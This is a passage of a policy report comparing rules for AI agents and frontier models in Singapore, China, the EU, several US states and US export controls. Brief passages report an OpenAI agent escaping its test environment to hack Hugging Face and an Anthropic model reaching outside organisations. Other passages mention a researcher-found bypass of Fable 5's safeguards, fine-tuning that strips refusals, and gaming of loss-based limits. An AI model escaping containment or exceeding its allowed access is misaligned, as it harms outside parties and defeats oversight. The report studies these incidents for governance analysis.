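The tiers direct human attention to the actions where mistakes do the most harm, which is the main thing a permission scheme should do. But tier 1 looks less safe than Dayos suggests. The person who requests a fix also confirms it, so an impostor who requests a password reset will confirm it too. Dayos could reset the password again, but it couldn't take back whatever the impostor had read. An "access request" in tier 1 is also hard to distinguish from a "permission modification" in tier 3, because granting someone access usually means changing their permissions.

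The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. If its account can install software on live systems, it could misread a ticket and do so regardless of the tier table. Tier 3 is a hard limit only if the account lacks that permission, and the case study doesn't specify whether it does.

Other companies in the framework set different limits on their agents. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents draft memos on where a customer's wealth comes from, and staff make all the decisions. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, with heavier review at the higher ones. By default, it also confines agents built into other companies' software to that software. When IMDA published the case, MSD was still building software to enforce its policies on agents at the highest levels while they run.

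### A voluntary framework

Singapore's framework is voluntary. IMDA usually writes that organisations "should consider" a measure. The framework has no filing requirement, inspector or fine, and IMDA says it will keep revising the text.

There is some evidence that companies are interested in the framework. More than 60 gave IMDA feedback on the first version, and version 1.5 added 14 case studies from companies and a government agency. But these organisations are unlikely to be typical, since they chose to describe their own work to a regulator. Their accounts show that the recommended limits are workable, but not how many other companies follow the framework or whether these organisations would have acted differently without it.

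### China's three kinds of decision

The Chinese text comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services, the state planning commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). According to the full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it has 38 numbered items, most of which are industrial policy. For example, half of the items describe 19 uses the government wants to encourage, from diagnosing crop pests to organising court files.

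Item 6 is the closest to a permission rule. It calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions reserved for the user
- decisions the agent may take with the user's authorisation
- decisions the agent may take alone

The user keeps the right to know what the agent does by itself and has the final say over it. The agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

The invoice agent's manifest already sorts decisions in this way. A person decides whether to change a supplier's bank account, a €4,000 payment needs approval, and a €600 payment goes through automatically. But item 6 doesn't specify which decisions belong in each of the three groups, so a company that let its agent pay €50,000 on its own could also claim to have drawn a clear boundary. It is also unclear what the final say means once a payment has left the account. To give the user a real veto, the company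 would have to delay payments or notify the user before sending them.

Item 11 sets out how closely the state will supervise different agents. In sensitive sectors and key industries, CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the agencies want to rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The text doesn't explain how to recall an agent. A recall could mean switching the agent off, but a developer might also fix the problem by removing one permission.

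Geopolitechs also reports that Chinese and American experts differ in outlook. Many Chinese experts think fears of runaway agents are overstated, because people can still cap agents' compute and credit, limit their access and shut them down. That view is reasonable for an agent with a few narrow tools, but much less so for one that can run its own code on the open internet.

### Do the Opinions bind anyone?

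The Opinions don't directly create duties that a regulator could enforce against a private company. They have no effective date and no penalties, and under many items officials are to "explore", "encourage" or "study" something. Even under item 11, regulators act "in accordance with laws, regulations" and standards, so they would need a legal basis elsewhere to make a company file its agent or recall it.

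The official Chinese title also suggests that the document is guidance. The bilingual edition from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, gives the document's type as 实施意见, or "implementation opinions", a form that Chinese agencies use to steer policy. When they want to bind companies, they normally issue "measures" or "provisions" with numbered articles and legal consequences. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents the text as a way to carry out the national "AI+" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), an English report from the state news agency Xinhua, calls the document "implementation guidelines".

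The Opinions may still matter a great deal to the state sector. A state-owned bank would probably not ignore a document from three central agencies, even one that sets no fines. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, as summarised in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the Opinions are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and major platform companies, and give them rules for pilots, testing and rollout. Wang expects legislation to follow.

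Interim measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Some accounts give that date as the day the Opinions became enforceable, probably because they confuse the two texts. The three agencies that issued the Opinions were among the five that issued the measures. The measures cover AI companions and similar products. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as automated customer service. They therefore don't cover an invoice agent either.

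General laws bind companies that use agents. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which apply to AI systems that handle the data or networks they cover. A recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no detailed duties.

### Standards, and a binding rule for phones

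China's first follow-up to the Opinions was a set of seven national technical standards, published in June 2026, on how agents connect to one another. They cover identity codes, descriptions of what an agent can do, and tool calls, among other subjects. An inspector of the invoice agent would most need standards for auditing agents and for their transactions, which are still to come, as 周 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*.

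The series is numbered GB/Z 185-2026 (祝, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*). The prefix "GB/Z" marks it as guidance rather than a mandatory standard, which would be labelled "GB". China's cybersecurity standards committee also consulted from 29 July to 12 August on a draft guide to security when agents interact (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*).

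On 6 November, MIIT published a much firmer rule, a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. On one Nubia phone, for example, a user can already ask for a car home at six, and the agent works out the destination, opens a ride-hailing service and chooses the car and route.

Phone makers already need a network access licence to sell a phone in China, and MIIT has attached the new conditions to that licence. *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a summary of the notice in the business daily 每日经济新闻, lists the main conditions. The agent must pass compatibility checks during licence testing, and the device must go through a fraud-risk assessment. The maker must keep the device consistent with the version MIIT licensed, report major changes and have the device retested.

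*AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily Online article reposted by 东方财富网, describes two further conditions. A maker that wants to upgrade an agent on phones already in use has to send MIIT a plan and then a report, and experts review the upgrade before the maker can formally offer it to users. App stores are to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may operate their apps, and an agent may not force access to an app whose developer hasn't consented.

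The consent rule regulates what agents are permitted to do, and it works whichever model the phone maker uses. It also gives developers a lot of power over users, since a bank could refuse every agent, including one the customer wants to use. The rule doesn't distinguish between an agent's actions, so a bank that would let an agent check a balance but not make a payment has to build that distinction into its own app.

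Without the upgrade rule, a phone maker could pass the licence test with a cautious agent and later give it broader powers through an update. Expert review makes that harder, but it could also delay an urgent security fix.

By early December, neither a filing scheme for agents in general nor any penalty under the Opinions had emerged. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026), a Xinhua article that CAC posted on its website in mid-November, described the rules for agents so far and mentioned only the Opinions, the new standards and agents' first appearance in the government's annual work report.

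### China's earlier filing duties

China's older rules on AI services show how it regulates when it wants to bind companies. Rules in force since 2022 for recommendation algorithms and since 2023 for synthetic media require providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file their algorithms with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview for businesses, sets out these duties. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply the same test to chatbots and similar services.

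The authorities use these powers. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that seven generative AI services that run on phones completed their filing in July 2026. The same month, CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products. That figure covers the whole campaign, so we can't tell from it how many of the products had failed to file.

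Whether a service must file depends on its influence over the public, not on the actions it can take. A popular chatbot with no tools has to file, but an agent that pays one company's suppliers does not, because the 2023 measures exclude generative AI that a company uses internally and doesn't offer to the public. The lawyer Sarah Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection, and gave little guidance on autonomous agents.

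### What an inspector could ask about the invoice agent

Suppose an inspector visited the company with the invoice agent. The table shows what each text would give the inspector to work with.

| Text | Evidence to ask for | What would count as a breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Risk assessment, manifest, agent's identity record, log of approvals, result of a forbidden test payment | Nothing in law; a cap written only in the prompt would go against IMDA's advice | None from the framework |
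| China's Opinions | A self-assessment if this is office work; filing and test results if regulators treat it as finance and set such duties | The agent pays more than its user authorised | None in the text |
| China's generative AI measures | Filing and security assessment, if a supplier offers the agent to the public | A supplier launches a covered service without filing | CAC can order corrections or suspend the service |
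| China's phone notice | Licence tests, identity code, upgrade reports, app developers' declarations | A preinstalled agent forces its way into a banking app without the developer's consent | The maker's licence could be at risk |

Singapore's framework would give the inspector the best checklist, but it does not settle whether the agent should be allowed to make its €600 payment without approval. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require approval. Elsewhere it describes, without criticism, agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The €600 payment fits the second description but not the first, so even a binding version of the framework would need to state an amount.

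Under China's Opinions, the inspector would first have to decide what kind of agent this is, because that determines the paperwork the company needs. Paying invoices is ordinary office work, which points to self-assessment. But it also moves money, and the agencies intend to supervise agents more the closer they get to finance. The text doesn't make clear which description applies.

The inspector would learn almost nothing about payments from the generative AI filing, because one filing could cover a model used in both a read-only agent and an agent with no payment cap.

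Only the phone notice describes a breach that an inspector could easily reproduce, by taking a retail phone and asking its agent to use an app whose developer has refused consent. There are also far fewer phone makers than deployers, and inspecting every deployer would be a huge task. The share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3 per cent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to survey data in the Xinhua article by 周 and colleagues.

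However, anyone who doesn't need a phone can easily avoid the notice. The invoice agent could run on the company's server and send payment orders straight to the bank, without involving a phone maker or app store.

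## Rules triggered by training compute in the EU, California and New York

The EU, California and New York regulate AI developers according to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each law sets a threshold, and a developer above it must assess its model's risks, write a safety framework that explains how it manages them, and report serious incidents. California and New York also apply a revenue test, so their rules depend partly on the size of the company.

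None of these laws bans holding or publishing a particular set of model weights. A developer that meets the laws' requirements can release a model of any size, including as an open-weight model.

### Thresholds, deadlines and fines

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Annual revenue | No test | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million |
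| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

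The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every developer of such a model has some duties, such as keeping technical documentation. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

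A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that regulators presume a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. The Code names four risks that every developer of such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must test the model both with single questions and as part of an agent with tools. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it. This is the closest the EU's rules come to banning a model, but the developer sets the risk levels and is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

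California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can fine them for breaking it. A vague framework therefore carries less risk of a fine than a precise one. The law focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These include catastrophes caused by a model that carries out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, but an invoice agent's loss of €9,500 to a fraudster would fall far below the threshold.

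New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach but allows much less time to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's later amendments brought the Act closer to California's disclosure rules.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Without such audits, a state has to rely largely on developers' own accounts of themselves. SB 315 is the first state law to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

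A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Counting the operations

Developers and regulators usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

```
operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters could fall on either side of the EU's line, depending on how much text the developer uses:

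```
15 trillion tokens:  6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24
20 trillion tokens:  6 × 10^11 × 2.0 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25
```

The model crosses 10^25 at about 16.7 trillion tokens. A developer could stop training at 16.5 trillion and have nearly the same model without the presumption of systemic risk. The same model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, which US export controls have also used.

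Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, half as many as the 100-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

The formula covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or behaving well. Both the EU and California count this later training towards the total.

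### Why compute is an imperfect measure of capability

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much of the improvement in leading models came from better software and how much from extra compute.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes later training. One reply there suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded that threshold.

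In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, but it must publish a report before release only for models that exceed that threshold. Anthropic could therefore have to publish a safety framework but not a report on one of its best models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains more efficiently.

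Distillation makes the problem worse. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 10 billion. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the teacher's weights don't change:

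```
teacher writes the text:   2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 1 × 10^24
student trains on it:      6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23
total:                                             1.3 × 10^24
```

The AI Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) count the compute used to generate training text, but the student is still at only about an eighth of the EU threshold. They don't mention the compute used to train the teacher. New York's legislature anticipated this problem in its 2025 text, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

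Models can also do better by working longer on each question. The 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it reasons for 100,000 tokens first. None of this counts as training compute, and neither does giving the model a web browser or a payment tool.

The company that modifies a model is often not the one that trained it. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, that company counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^24. A business that trained the same model further on a billion tokens of its own documents would use 6 × 10^20, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The threshold spares small businesses from obligations meant for large developers, but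 even a short training run can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

SB 53 is less clear about whether a company that slightly modifies somebody else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer too. The law adds the compute used for any later modifications to that of the original training run. The revenue test would exempt most such companies from the main duties anyway.

### Enforcement since August 2026

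On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. One office can realistically question that many companies.

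The Commission's requests for information matter because developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders can only guess whether a model exceeded the threshold, but the Commission can fine a company that gives it false or incomplete information.

The first difficult case involves agents. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. These details come from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor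 their models' use.

In September a spokesman had already warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work reasonably well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but much less well for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

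Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exemption applies to a model that breaks out of a simulated test and attacks a real company. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, IT之家 reports.

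New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until January. In Congress, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Under the bill, a violation that lasted a week could cost $1.75 million, more than California's maximum.

### Agents as systems under the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't define the word "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model falls under two sets of rules. The model's developer has the duties described above. The agent is an "AI system", and the Act places separate duties on the company that supplies it (the provider) and on the deployer. The training-compute threshold doesn't affect these separate duties.

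Most duties for AI systems under the EU AI Act depend on whether the system is "high-risk", which depends largely on its intended purpose. High-risk areas include recruitment, education and credit scoring. Nannini and colleagues classify common kinds of agent, including one that reads invoices, checks them against orders and triggers payments. In their analysis, this agent is not high-risk, although data protection law applies to it. It would become high-risk if it assessed people's creditworthiness. An agent that can make payments from a company's account may therefore have fewer duties under the Act than one that only ranks job applicants.

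General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single intended purpose. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat them as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer, such as a line telling customers not to use the agent for hiring, wouldn't be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

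Deployers can also change an agent's legal status. If the company with the invoice agent started using it to decide which customers get credit, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider would have to help with documentation and testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers shouldn't adapt its system in this way.

For high-risk systems, the provider has to design the agent so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

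Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight rules suit systems that companies buy so that nobody has to supervise them. The evidence that people give approval out of habit supports their concern.

### Does any provision limit tools or permissions?

Only one provision of the AI Act comes close to a hard permission rule. A deployer that uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule specifies the action and the number of approvals, and applies regardless of which model produced the match. But it covers only one use, and lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities.

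The model chapter's criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk include "the tools it has access to". Better tools can therefore bring a model under the stricter rules, but those rules don't remove any of the tools. The Code of Practice lists access controls and safeguards for agents among the measures developers can choose from.

The Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems may be the most promising route to regulating what agents are permitted to do. Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard implementing it must address an agent's privileges and require limits on them to be enforced outside the model. That would make least privilege close to a legal duty. The European standards bodies were still drafting the cybersecurity standard when the paper appeared in April, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

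They also recommend that a provider begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory would resemble the invoice agent's permission manifest, and an inspector could test it the same way. But the Act wouldn't set any of the numbers in the manifest. The company would still choose the €10,000 cap and the €1,000 approval threshold, as it would under SB 53 and RAISE, which don't regulate ordinary deployers.

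### OpenAI's proposal to measure by perplexity

If compute is a poor measure of capability, regulators could use a different one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued on 22 November 2026 that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If it gives the correct token a probability of only one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so a lower number is better. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the model's loss, which is 0.69 for a perplexity of 2 and 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

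Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Developers would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best model in about four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years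 at the old one.

Log-perplexity is difficult to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any shared limit. Measuring per character on the same text would fix this part of the problem.

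### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

It misses what models learn after pretraining, above all from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published figures with Anthropic's internal capability index, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

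| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so their scores are not perfectly comparable. But OpenAI's own data also suggest that such scores do not reliably track capability. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

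Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, which would let them avoid the limit. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

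A perplexity cap might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models of a given perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts it would, because companies facing a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

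Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures. These measures are harder to game than a single number, but they require far more judgement than counting operations, and a regulator would have to defend that judgement when a company objected.

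Kaplan links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. That rule would restrict what the model may do inside the company, regardless of its perplexity or training compute.

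## US export controls: from model weights to model access

Export controls can block a transaction, while the compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York mostly determine which developers have to write documents and report incidents. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go abroad. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

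The US government has tried twice to apply export controls to AI models. The first attempt, in January 2025, covered model weights, but BIS never enforced it. The second, in June 2026, covered access to two Anthropic models and made one of them unavailable to all customers for 19 days.

### Controls on items and controls on buyers

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. A seller uses the item's number and the destination to determine whether the sale needs a licence. The entries are largely technical specifications, so the seller can often do this without knowing much about the customer.

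End-use and end-user controls apply because of how the buyer will use an item or who the buyer is, even if the item is ordinary. In June 2026, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software that went to Huawei or its affiliates without a licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that US rules applied to these German products because the factories used equipment based on US technology.

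BIS can also impose a control on a single company by privately notifying it, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

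US export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule limited chip exports to much of the world and added item 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of advanced AI models. It required a licence for closed weights, which the developer keeps to itself, if training had used 10^26 operations or more.

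The rule exempted open-weight models. Export law generally exempts software that is already in wide public circulation, and a licence requirement would make little sense for a file that anyone can download. But the exemption also created an odd incentive to publish weights, because a developer that couldn't get a licence to send them to one foreign customer could, on the face of the rule, release them to everyone instead.

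The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) dealt with several other ways around the control. It covered weights that a foreign company produced in a data centre with advanced US chips, much as the rule in the Bosch case covered German sensors. It also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions made abroad, so a small amount of retraining wouldn't have freed a model from the licence requirement. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses a third of the original training compute. Companies from a group of close allies could receive weights without a licence, but only if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines.

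Cloud providers had to watch for customers from outside that group who wanted help training a model above the threshold. BIS called this a "red flag" because weights are digital, so the customer could easily send them on to a country for which exports required a licence. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, but a customer who did could lie.

Some accounts describe the Diffusion Rule as rescinded, and others as unenforced. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement did not change the Code of Federal Regulations, so the rule's text stayed there until BIS formally removed it through an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*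 (2026) confirms that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

The November rule deleted 4E091 along with most of the rest, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list therefore no longer has an entry for AI model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips.

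### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave a small group of partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

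On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic exported either model or gave any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers the same day.

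Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the US, such as a Canadian living in California, and cut off Americans travelling abroad. Anthropic would have needed something like a passport check for every user, including the employees of every business that built a product on the models.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. The second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes, let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because the government had approved the people who would use it.

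Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier, which blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic reports that, in over 99% of cases, the classifier stops the technique Amazon found. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

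| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A small group of cyber-defence partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on Commerce's list |
| From 1 July | General public, with the new classifier | The listed organisations, with talks on adding more |

### Fast but indiscriminate

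Few regulators can act this quickly. Commerce had to write to only one company, which could cut off access because customers used the models through its own service and a few large cloud providers. The letter would have achieved very little against an open-weight model, as would an EU recall.

But the order couldn't block some uses of a model and allow others. If the invoice agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on 12 June, although its manifest let it do nothing except read invoices and pay listed suppliers. The company could have moved the agent to Opus 4.8, which the letter didn't cover, and kept the same manifest. Americans the order wasn't aimed at also lost access.

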